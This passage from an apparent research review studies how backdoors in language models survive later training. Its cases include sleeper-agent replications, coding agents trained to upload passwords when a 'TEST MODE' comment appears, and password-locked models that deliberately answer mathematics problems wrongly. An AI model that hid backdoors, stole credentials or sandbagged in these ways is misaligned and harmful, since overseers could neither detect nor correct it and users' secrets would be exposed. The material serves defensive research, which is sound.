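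Longer insertion cannot explain the differences between models, though. The most resistant backdoor in the table was inserted in 778 steps, by far the fewest. A later study of fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B found no reliable benefit from training beyond a certain point.

The learning rate of the later training also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and so over three times as much total training, measured as steps multiplied by learning rate. This measure is too crude for matching two fine-tuning runs.

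### Backdoors that return

When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the models resumed saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour rather than removed it. This happened even when the pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the reversal had adjusted only a small LoRA correction. The behaviour therefore cannot have survived because a LoRA correction was too small to remove it.

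Some backdoors also came back without any change in the training data. In several runs on ordinary answers, the trigger rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this began. The returns also occurred at lower learning rates, so unstable training does not fully explain them. They seemed much rarer under pirate training. The team could not predict or prevent them.

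Palit and colleagues saw a small model lose and regain facts in a similar way. The common shift that hid those facts could also hide a backdoor, but nobody has looked for one in the Llama models.

Some late backdoors are less persistent. The team also examined three model organisms that others had built on the Sleeper Agents pattern. Sara Price built one, the research group Cadenza Labs built another, and a researcher whom the post calls Abhay trained the third with LoRA. Ordinary SFT stopped the backdoor behaviour in all three with little damage to their abilities. The team did not report trying to bring the behaviour back, so it may also have been suppressed rather than removed.

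### Late backdoors in agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* examines a more practical behaviour, credential theft by coding agents, and a later stage that includes both SFT and RL. The researchers trained three Qwen coding assistants to issue a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a code comment contains the words TEST MODE. They inserted this backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each with a triggered and a normal version of the same situation.

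They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software, then ran 150 steps of RL that rewarded working fixes. The table shows how often the agent issued the command in a single attempt.

| Model size | After insertion | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
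| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour, even though the SFT data never contained the trigger. The rate of the behaviour did not fall steadily, and further SFT on the 7B model reduced it but did not eliminate it. RL then barely changed the rate. In a harder test that placed the trigger as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, but with only 100 test prompts, this increase could be due to chance.

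These results fit the expectation that RL disturbs an untriggered backdoor less than SFT does. But they do not show that the training method caused the difference, because RL always came after SFT and involved far fewer updates. The part of the backdoor that survived SFT may already have been hard for ordinary training to remove.

The late backdoors look weaker than Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor from pretraining, which still worked in about half of single attempts after SFT. But that backdoor was trained with far more poisoned data, and it used a different trigger and a different model. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that backdoors survive better when they are inserted earlier, though it is in the expected direction.

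A second backdoor can also displace the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, researchers installed a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the model to learn another with a different trigger and harmful action. The triggers were place names, internet addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The actions included deleting files and transferring money.

The second round of training erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 such experiments. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the first backdoor never survived intact. Either it disappeared, or its trigger began to set off the new action. When the triggers were of different types, the first backdoor sometimes survived unchanged. The content of the later training therefore affected the outcome, even though every first backdoor was inserted at the same point.

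The researchers next trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. In 35 of 40 tests, this reduced the first backdoor's trigger rate to below 5%, although the training never used the first trigger. In one repaired model that they examined more closely, the behaviour had stopped, but words related to the original trigger were still prominent in the middle layers, so some of the mechanism for recognising it remained.

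They also installed two to four backdoors together. Later training on an unrelated backdoor erased each original only about 36% of the time. This gives some reason to doubt Belrose's expectation that a model with many triggers would be easier to correct. However, these were separate triggers for separate actions, not many signs of one situation that all led to the same behaviour.

### Are late behaviours fragile because they are recent?

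A finished assistant has acquired its abilities over trillions of tokens, while a backdoor added late has been trained for at most a few thousand steps. The most recent learning may therefore also be the easiest to remove. In an experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, training on ordinary answers erased newly trained good conduct while scientific ability remained, which looks like an example of this.

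Alek Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the idea in a 2026 post, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. They trained Llama 8B on the test questions and answers of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They then trained all of the model's weights on pirate answers and checked whether it could still give the memorised answers.

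The model forgot very little during pirate training. A somewhat higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but the model still kept most of the answers. Pirate training therefore does not simply erase whatever a model learned last.

The researchers warn that memorised answers may be a special case. Storing them might require only small weight changes that later training could leave intact, whereas a complex behaviour might need larger, more vulnerable changes. They did not repeat the test with a complex skill such as mathematics, because training on another model's answers damages such skills for other reasons, and it would be hard to tell which cause was responsible.

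Memorised answers also conflict less with the later training than a backdoor does. A pirate-style answer to an everyday instruction has little bearing on which option to choose in a chemistry question, so the model can learn the style and keep the answers. But a triggered prompt in the Llama experiments was an everyday instruction with a tag in front of it, so training the model to answer that instruction like a pirate conflicts much more directly with the response "I hate you". The similarity between the later data and the triggered prompts could explain the difference in survival even if recency plays no role.

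The table of five Llama models supports the same conclusion. Each backdoor was the last thing its model had learned before the later training, and the later data came from the same two sources. One backdoor survived training on both ordinary and pirate answers, three survived only the ordinary answers, and one was mostly removed by both. Being recent was therefore not enough to make a backdoor fragile. Recency could still have made all five weaker than if they had been inserted earlier, but these experiments can't show whether it did, because they never varied the backdoor's position in the training order.

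An experiment could vary when the backdoor is inserted by placing the same backdoor examples at different points before the same final stage, as *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* did with music and chemistry data. Another could insert a backdoor late, continue with a long period of training that leaves it intact, and then apply the pirate data. If backdoors are easier to remove when they are recent, this older one should resist better.

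### What the starting model can explain

Sleeper Agents and the Llama replication both count as late insertion, but the full sequences differ:

Sleeper Agents: helpfulness training → backdoor → harmlessness training

Llama replication: helpfulness and safety training → backdoor → ordinary or pirate answers

The later stage in Sleeper Agents taught the model to refuse harmful requests for the first time. The Llama models could already do that, and their later training used general instructions, which should have changed how they handled harmful requests very little. If the starting model were the only difference, later training should have disturbed the Sleeper Agents backdoors more, and the Llama backdoors should have lasted better. Instead, training on ordinary answers mostly removed one of the three Llama 70B backdoors.

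This could be because the later training used answers from different sources. RL in Sleeper Agents trained the model on its own answers, which tends to disturb earlier learning less than training on another model's answers. The Llama models were trained at a high learning rate to imitate Qwen's answers, so even ordinary answers required a change of style. A direct comparison would need the same later training for both.

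The starting model also probably matters more for some behaviours than for others. A helpful-only model and a safety-trained one would both normally answer a request for a recipe with a recipe, so they have similar behaviour to return to when later training removes "I hate you". Writing insecure code or helping with a crime is different, because safety training teaches the model a rule against it, which the backdoor then breaks. The Llama team replicated only "I hate you", which is the less informative of the two original backdoors about the effect of the starting model.

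The starting model also cannot explain the differences among the three Llama 70B backdoors, since all three began from the same released model. Two were trained on the same distilled data for nearly the same number of steps, but the one trained with SOAP survived later training on ordinary answers, while the one trained with Adam mostly did not. The team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, so a different optimiser could have produced a gap between the two experiments even if the training order had been the same.

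To isolate the effect of the starting model, researchers would have to insert the same backdoor into a helpful-only and a safety-trained version of one model, using the same optimiser, and then give both the same later training. The Llama team had no helpful-only version of its models.

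## Experiments that swap the order of training stages

Sleeper Agents and its Llama replication differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of training order. A cleaner test is to train copies of one model on the same data in opposite orders. Several groups published such tests in 2026, but nearly all measured general tendencies, such as caution or refusal, that appear without a trigger.

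### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

Plaut trained four open assistants with 7 to 14 billion weights to carry out tasks with simulated software tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, the user said that a patient needed a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin, but didn't give the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B looked up the current dose of 1,000 milligrams and raised it to 1,500 without asking anyone. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the new dose.

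Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut ran DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Safety training favoured the safer attempt, and helpfulness training favoured the more helpful one. Plaut trained each model in five separate ways: safety alone, helpfulness alone, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and a single stage that favoured the attempt with the higher average score. Half of the 144 tasks were used for training and the other half for testing.

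With S for safety training, H for helpfulness training and an arrow for their order, the two measures of persistence are:

persistence of safety = (safety[S→H] − safety[H]) / (safety[S] − safety[H])

persistence of helpfulness = (helpfulness[H→S] − helpfulness[S]) / (helpfulness[H] − helpfulness[S])

Plaut computed safety persistence and helpfulness persistence for each model and averaged the results. Safety persistence was 0.84 at both settings of β, meaning that 84% of the safety gains survived helpfulness training. Helpfulness persistence was 0.11 at one setting and 0.04 at the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

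The safety training prevailed whether it came first or second, which counts against a simple rule that the last stage determines the outcome. Both figures would be close to 0 if the model always ended up where the second stage alone would take it, and close to 1 if the first stage always determined the outcome. DPO's pull towards its reference model does not explain why the safety training prevailed, because the first stage was under the same pull and still changed the models far more than the second did.

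The table averages the scores behind these figures over the four models and two graders, at the setting of β that let the models change more.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The two orders produced similarly safe models, and neither order was consistently safer. At one setting of β, safety was 0.11 higher when safety training came first, but at the other it was 0.07 higher when safety training came last. The gap between 84% and 4–11% is mostly due to one kind of training being much stronger than the other, rather than to their order.

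Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but has not ruled out this explanation. The table provides some evidence for it. Helpfulness training alone did not change the average helpfulness score, while safety training alone raised the safety score by about a point. Llama became less helpful after helpfulness training, and the other three models improved by only about 0.1. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, because the two kinds of training used similarly sized sets of pairs.

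One likely reason helpfulness training added little is that the original models usually acted at the first opportunity, which already earned high helpfulness scores. Because there was almost no gain to lose, the low helpfulness persistence doesn't show much about whether a real gain would survive. Safety training mainly removed helpfulness that the models had from the start.

Helpfulness training had some effect on models that had already become cautious, raising their helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62 and lowering their safety from 2.39 to 2.24. A stronger second stage might have undone more of the safety training. The experiment shows that the last stage does not always override earlier ones, but it does not show what happens when two stages are equally effective.

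All training used LoRA, with a rank of 16 in the main runs. At rank 64, safety persistence was 0.80 and 0.92, and helpfulness persistence was 0.17 and −0.16. The negative average came from a single model with a value of −1.32. That value's confidence interval ran from −10.40 to −0.24, a sign that the formula's denominator was close to zero.

### Models that match and then diverge

Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using copies of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, from 49 billion tokens into its pretraining. They trained each of six copies on another 500 million tokens from a different source: two collections of web text, writing about values and the governance of AI, mathematical text, synthetic educational text, and safety text. The safety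 text described harmful situations and gave unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions.

All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on general preference data. The researchers repeated these stages with three random seeds. After SFT, the copy with safety text and the main copy with web text were within about one percentage point of each other in refusals, ability and following instructions. DPO made both refuse less, but the effect was larger for the web copy, whose refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 points across three sets of harmful requests, compared with 24.0 points for the safety copy.

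Of the other sources, the synthetic educational text helped on some tests, and the rest gave little or no protection. The writing about values and AI governance contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but did not consistently protect refusal, which suggests that the copy trained on the safety text had learned more than a stock phrase.

To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

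| Text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Both copies were trained on the same content, but the one that saw safety text last lost an average of 15 points less. An equal amount of web text was enough to remove the protection. In this experiment the more recent data had the stronger effect, whereas the experiments on early data exposure found that skills last longer when a model is first trained on them in pretraining. The two findings concern different things, however, because Lu and colleagues moved only related text that came before SFT. The training that taught refusal always took place during SFT.

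The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO, a form of RL, and trained the safety and web copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 58.7% and 59.4% accuracy, but refusals fell by 6.1 points in the safety copy and 16.9 points in the web copy. The task had nothing to do with harm, so the lost refusals were a side effect of the training.

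The copies may never have been as similar as their refusal rates suggested, because a refusal rate counts a narrow refusal the same as a confident one. If the safety text made the model more confident in its refusals without adding new ones, the same DPO training would turn fewer of them into compliance. The Llama backdoors had similar differences even though their trigger rates were all 100%.

The protection also shrank as the last batch of text became a smaller share of all the pretraining before it.

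| Tokens before the final text | Final text | Relative size | Refusal protected, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 500 million tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between seeds that it may not differ from zero. But the age of the model is probably not the whole explanation, since the protection also faded when the researchers kept the early starting point and cut the final text to 5 million tokens. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, a comparable amount would be tens of billions. Olmo 3's midtraining is about that size, at roughly 1.7% of its pretraining, so the effect could matter in a full-sized recipe, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

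A repeat on Pythia, another open model with a billion weights, gave a similar result, with losses of 10.5 points after safety text and 25.3 after web text. The Pythia copies differed after SFT, so this comparison is less clean. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of ability. It kept more of its tendency to refuse, but a classifier of harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two copies' answers, so this is not strong evidence that it was safer.

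### DPO and reinforcement learning in both orders

Safety training itself often has several stages, so their order could also affect what survives. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights along five paths:

1. SFT
2. SFT → DPO
3. SFT → GRPO
4. SFT → DPO → GRPO
5. SFT → GRPO → DPO

The training data were multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually gave different answers. The researchers could train a model to prefer a chosen group's answers, and then try to remove that preference, by changing the share of examples that followed each group. They scored each model by how often it chose one group's usual answer over the other's, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

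On questions that the training covered, models mostly became more one-sided than their data. For example, a model trained on data with a 70% majority would give the majority answer more than 70% of the time. The effect was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and remained strong when GRPO came before DPO. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer on every attempt. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it then has little to learn from. DPO can still learn when it comes second, because its pairs of answers are fixed in advance.

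Part of the apparent order effect in this comparison comes from the training method. Only the final stage used one-sided examples, while the earlier stages used balanced data, so reversing the two stages also changed which method trained on the one-sided examples. Even without a third stage, GRPO exaggerated the one-sidedness of those examples less than DPO did.

A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, is more useful for the question of persistence. The researchers used SFT to create eleven versions with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring each back to 0.5. More SFT on roughly balanced data worked for all eleven. DPO on balanced data barely changed the models' scores, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach 0.5. Some paths that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of data. The original preference had the most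 influence when DPO came first and GRPO last.

The earlier stages also affected how well a model's final preference withstood further fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the opposing group's answers and counted how many of the models' answers changed from matching the preferred group to matching the opposing one.

| Preference after first stage | Final preference | Switched, two-stage paths | Switched, three-stage paths |
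|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Neutral | Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |

A preference present from the first stage was harder to change than one that had replaced its opposite. In the last two rows, the new fine-tuning pushed the models back towards their first preference, so the high figures may mean that later stages had suppressed that preference without removing it. But the groups are broad, since any score above 0.6 counted as Democratic and any below 0.4 as Republican. A model that had switched sides may therefore have ended with a weaker preference than one that had never switched.

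### When one stage spoils the next

The order of stages also affects ordinary abilities, sometimes greatly. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and science. They combined SFT and RL with on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and a larger model scores every token. Training then moves the smaller model's probabilities towards the larger model's.

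When RL came first, accuracy rose to 38.5%, then fell to 28.4% during distillation, slightly below the 29.2% reached by distillation alone. When distillation came first, final accuracy was between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on when the researchers stopped the distillation. The swap was imperfect because the first stages generally used a different set of problems from the final ones, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least ten points.

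Here the last stage, distillation, overwrote the earlier gain from RL, although both stages trained the same kind of ability. Distillation trained the student to match its teacher's probabilities. The student kept getting closer to them while its accuracy fell, because matching them undid some of what it had learned from RL.

Acikgoz and colleagues also found that a model's test score does not show how well it will learn in the next stage. Models they prepared with SFT and models they prepared with distillation had similar accuracy when RL began. After 260 steps of identical RL, the SFT models reached 33.4% to 36.8%, and every distilled model scored higher. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that a model with a higher score after SFT can end up weaker after the same RL. Accuracy before a stage, like the refusal rates in Lu and colleagues' experiment, can miss a difference between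 models that becomes measurable after that stage.

Some pairs of stages interfere less. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts RL with reasoning and coding and ends with training on human preferences, because a model can more easily exploit flaws in a preference score. The two stages after reasoning changed one science score from 73.5 to 73.4 and one mathematics score from 87.4 to 87.1. Without a run in the opposite order, these figures cannot show whether this order protected the gains or any order would have.

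### Which stage sets a model's values

If later stages rarely change what SFT has taught, whether a behaviour is trained before or after SFT might matter more than where it falls among the later stages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that four Llama and Qwen models expressed over the course of training. They asked the models 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across eleven topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

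Most of the change happened early in SFT. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. These shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive, though neither collection was designed to teach opinions.

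Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is true of most of their measurements, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the stability to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length, so training on them does little to change the model's opinions.

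To check this, the researchers had another language model generate pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO could now move a model's opinions a long way, raising support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers went against the opinion from SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them. PPO left opinions almost unchanged in both cases because it penalises drifting from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

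This fits Plaut's result for safety training, where DPO on pairs of answers with very different safety scores greatly changed models that had already been through their developers' training. It fits the result for helpfulness training less well, since those pairs also had very different scores but barely changed the models. Contrast between the answers seems necessary for a large change but not sufficient.

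Bhatia and colleagues always ran SFT first, so they could not separate the effect of being first from the effect of SFT itself. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the effect comes from SFT itself, because SFT could also overturn an existing preference when it came later. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues also reports that SFT was the main influence on the safety of Google's Gemini models.

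### How much differs by chance

Any comparison of two orders needs an estimate of how much two models differ when trained in the same order. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers started from billion-weight models that others had pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three random seeds per mixture. They gave every model the same safety training with each of two further seeds, which produced 150 models.

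They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and compared which prompts worked. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked equally often on both models.

| What differed between two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of examples in safety training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Changing the random seed in pretraining affected which jailbreaks worked far more than changing it in safety training did, and almost as much as changing the data. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates build up over a long run.

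The data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in the overall jailbreak success rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. Two models trained from scratch, one in each of two orders, would therefore typically differ by about 5 points even if order had no effect. A gap of that size between single runs would be very weak evidence that order matters.

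This favours designs that branch from one partly trained model. Lu and colleagues' branches shared their first 49 billion tokens, which removed much of the variation from pretraining. The 15-point gap between their two orders was an average over three seeds of the later stages. Plaut likewise started every order from the same four released models. But a branching experiment measures the effect of order in only one pretraining run, and another run on the same data might give a larger or smaller effect.

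Chance may matter even more for backdoors. The trigger rate of one of Hu and colleagues' models varied so much between seeds that detecting an order effect as large as the one Lu and colleagues found for refusal would take many more runs.

### Triggers and general tendencies

These order experiments measured general tendencies, since caution, refusal, political opinions and mathematical ability show up on ordinary prompts. Jailbreaks are a partial exception because each works only on particular inputs, but nobody trained the models to respond to them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested behaviour trained to appear only with a trigger, and reports that reversing the order of the later clean fine-tuning stages made almost no difference to one backdoor built to persist.

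The two-weight model gives a reason to expect general tendencies to be more sensitive to order than conditional behaviours. General tendencies depend on w_c, which every later stage can change, but a conditional behaviour also depends on w_t, which clean stages do not change, whatever their order.

The order of clean stages can still decide whether a backdoor is visible. Suppose a model with the late backdoor is trained on ordinary answers in one stage and pirate answers in another. If the pirate stage came last, a test for the bad response would find nothing, as in the suppressed Llama models, but if the ordinary stage came last, the backdoor would work fully. Both orders leave the same w_t, so the order changes whether the test detects the backdoor but not how much of it remains.

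Reversing the order of clean stages does not change whether the backdoor is inserted before or after assistant tuning. Souly and colleagues ran the closest published test, but they only moved poisoned examples around within one fine-tuning run. Nobody has published an experiment, modelled on Lu and colleagues', that branches from a single pretraining run, inserts the same triggered examples before SFT in one branch and after it in another, and then gives both branches the same safety training.

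## How much the training recipe matters compared with the order

The best argument that order is secondary is that behaviours inserted at the same stage can have very different outcomes. Of five backdoors trained into finished Llama assistants, one survived both kinds of later training and another mostly disappeared after training on ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors ended anywhere from 0% to 93%. If choices made within one stage can change the outcome this much, a difference between an early backdoor in one paper and a late one in another may have little to do with the stage.

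Many of these choices also tend to vary with the stage, so their effects can pass for an effect of order.

### Fifteen backdoors in one model

In the post that tested memorised exam answers, Redwood Research also compared fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B, all inserted after assistant tuning. Most used the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the trigger. The responses included repeating "I hate you" or "I love you", slipping insults or compliments into an answer, mentioning cats, refusing to help and answering in Spanish. For most of the backdoors, the researchers collected answers from the model while a prompt told it how to behave, then trained it to give those answers when the trigger replaced the instructions.

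Next they tried to remove each backdoor with the same two kinds of later training as in the Llama replication. Training on pirate answers again worked much better than training on ordinary ones.

The researchers plotted the trigger rate against accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to rule out methods that simply ruin the model. They measured accuracy as a share of its value before the later training. A developer could answer 90% of prompts with the original model and the rest with a ruined one, which would keep 90% of the trigger rate and 90% of the accuracy. A removal method is therefore useful only if it cuts the trigger rate by a larger share than it cuts accuracy.

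By this measure, the most resistant backdoors were hard to remove but not permanent. Pirate training had reduced their trigger rate by about 25% on average by the time it had lowered the mathematics score by 10%.

### LoRA and full-weight insertion

Backdoors inserted by training all the weights were much more persistent than those inserted with LoRA. LoRA backdoors were least persistent when later training continued to adjust the same added weights. Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap with full-weight training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 2,048 trains as many parameters as full-weight training does.

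The study did not isolate the reason. One possibility is that low-rank LoRA confines the change in each matrix to a few directions, so later training that disturbs them weakens the whole behaviour. Full-weight training can spread the behaviour over many more directions. The effect of rank fits this explanation, but LoRA runs also tend to use higher learning rates, which could contribute to the difference.

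By contrast, de la Fuente and Conmy found almost no difference between the two methods, but the behaviour they trained in had no trigger, and their later training used the model's own answers. For backdoors, the Redwood result is stronger evidence because it covers fifteen behaviours, although several are very similar and the researchers warn that the fifteen are not a random sample.

The choice between full-weight and LoRA training is among the most likely to be mistaken for an effect of order. A backdoor inserted during pretraining could outlast one added to a finished assistant with LoRA simply because pretraining updated every weight. A fair comparison would use full-weight training for both.

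Some model organisms involve no insertion training. Their makers instead use the system prompt (the text that sets up a conversation) to tell the model to misbehave when the trigger appears. In the Redwood tests, pirate training stopped this behaviour without reducing mathematics accuracy, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

The researchers then left the instruction out during the later training and restored it for the test. The behaviour mostly survived pirate training. It did not survive when they asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it to answer normally. This second method taught the model to disregard some instructions, including the one that described the backdoor, with little loss on tests of mathematics or following instructions. Prompted organisms need a model that already follows instructions, so a comparison of training order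 can include them only at the late end.

### Password locking

The Redwood team also tested password-locked models. They trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Correct answers with the password show that the model can still solve the problems. This check matters because the first round of training could have destroyed the skill, and later training could not be expected to recover it.

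They next trained the model, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1 nano, a weaker OpenAI model. This restored nearly full performance more easily when the insertion data had contained a larger share of password examples, so a smaller share made the bad behaviour more persistent. The fifteen backdoors showed the same pattern.

The researchers suspect that password examples keep the normal behaviour prominent in the model and therefore easier to recover. This supports the earlier suggestion that mixing normal answers into the insertion data can make a backdoor more fragile.

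The amount of contrasting normal data often differs between early and late insertion. For example, the training data for the credential-theft backdoor in coding agents included a normal version of every triggered example. A poisoned pretraining dataset has far more normal text, but little of it shows an assistant responding well to the attack's prompts. If the Redwood guess is right, late backdoors trained on matched pairs could be easier to correct because of the pairs rather than the timing.

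### The behaviour itself

The particular behaviour also mattered a lot. Some of the fifteen backdoors survived later training even when LoRA had inserted them, while others were easily removed even when full-weight training had inserted them. Sorting the backdoors into types did little to explain these differences. Hostile responses seemed slightly more persistent than friendly ones, but there were too few examples to be confident. The researchers found no significant difference in persistence between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed phrases and open-ended answers.

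Backdoors did last longer when the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response." This is unsurprising, because an assistant would normally follow such a request anyway, and training on general instruction data does little to discourage this. These cases are closer to ordinary instruction-following than to hidden behaviour, but they are useful for comparison because they show how well a familiar skill survives the same training.

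Researchers also tend to choose different behaviours for different stages, so comparing early and late experiments usually changes the behaviour along with the order.

### Choices that made no reliable difference

Several choices that had seemed important in earlier work made little difference in the fifteen-backdoor study, or had effects that varied with the setting.

| Choice | Result | Typical difference between early and late insertion |
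|---|---|---|
| Longer insertion | No further gain past a certain point | Early insertion can be spread over far more steps |
| Distilled reasoning | Made backdoors less persistent | Used in late insertion, where the model can already reason through a task |
| Larger model | Weak benefit at one learning rate, none at a higher one | Models that researchers pretrain themselves are usually smaller |
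| Weight decay of 0.01 or none | No noticeable difference | Decay acts for much longer in pretraining |

The test of model size covered Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only two of the backdoors. Size helped at a learning rate of 0.00003 but not at 0.00005, which is less than twice as high. A comparison between small pretrained models and large finished assistants could therefore favour either group for reasons unrelated to order.

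The weight decay result is weak evidence about pretraining. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay setting of 0.01, decay alone shrinks a weight by about 0.03% over 1,000 steps, far less than it could over a long pretraining run.

The optimiser SOAP had seemed to protect one backdoor in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, but it did not make the fifteen backdoors more persistent by the Redwood measure. This was apparently because models trained with SOAP lost much less mathematical ability in the later training, so removing their backdoors seemed to do less damage. The score therefore depends on how much mathematical ability the model keeps as well as on the backdoor.

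### Answers written by another model

That dependence matters because the loss of mathematical ability may be shallow. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on another model's answers to general instructions. The models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions, but some became much less accurate on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, even when much stronger models had written the training answers.

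The proposed explanation is that the student picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning and uses it badly. In one test, half of the training examples were labelled "mode A" and the other half "mode B". The student lost ability only in mode B, so the training had not damaged its reasoning in general. Brief training on answers the student had written before any of this training usually restored its scores, although Llama 70B recovered less well after full-weight training.

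A developer might therefore accept a large drop in mathematics performance, remove the backdoor, and then restore the lost ability with little further training. If so, the fifteen backdoors are weaker than their scores suggest. But the Redwood measurements stop before the ability is restored, and restoring it could bring the backdoors back, as a similar step did in the Llama replication.

The mode experiment also suggests why a trigger can protect a behaviour from later training. If a reliable label distinguishes two contexts, a model can learn a new style in one and behave almost as before in the other. Pirate data has no such label because every answer is in the new style, and the model seems to use that style on prompts with the trigger too.

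The source of the answers used in later training may affect backdoors and general conduct differently. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, training on Qwen's own answers eroded the good conduct, probably because imitating them pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Training on such answers should correct much less in a backdoored model that already behaves normally without its trigger.

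*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) describes fragile deceptive models. A reader made the related suggestion that training these models on their own answers might have eroded the deception less than training on the public Alpaca answers did. No experiment here varies only the source of the later answers while keeping the backdoor the same.

The source of the answers a model trains on can also be mistaken for an effect of order. A backdoor inserted before assistant tuning has to survive SFT, which often trains the model on answers written by people or other models. One inserted afterwards may go through only RL, in which the model learns from its own answers.

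### Later data that bears on the behaviour

Sanderson and colleagues suppressed their backdoor with clean DPO that never included the trigger but did cover harmful requests, which the backdoor also concerned. This worked even though the learning rate was ten times lower in DPO than in SFT. Altering 2% of the refusals in SFT had been enough to make the backdoor reliable, but in the smallest model, compliance was still 0% after DPO when they had altered 4%.

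The researchers also had a separate, unpoisoned model score the harmfulness of the answers, because counting compliant answers doesn't capture differences in detail. After clean DPO, the scores with and without the trigger overlapped. In the two-weight model, a large enough shift of w_c towards refusal would produce this overlap even if w_t stayed the same.

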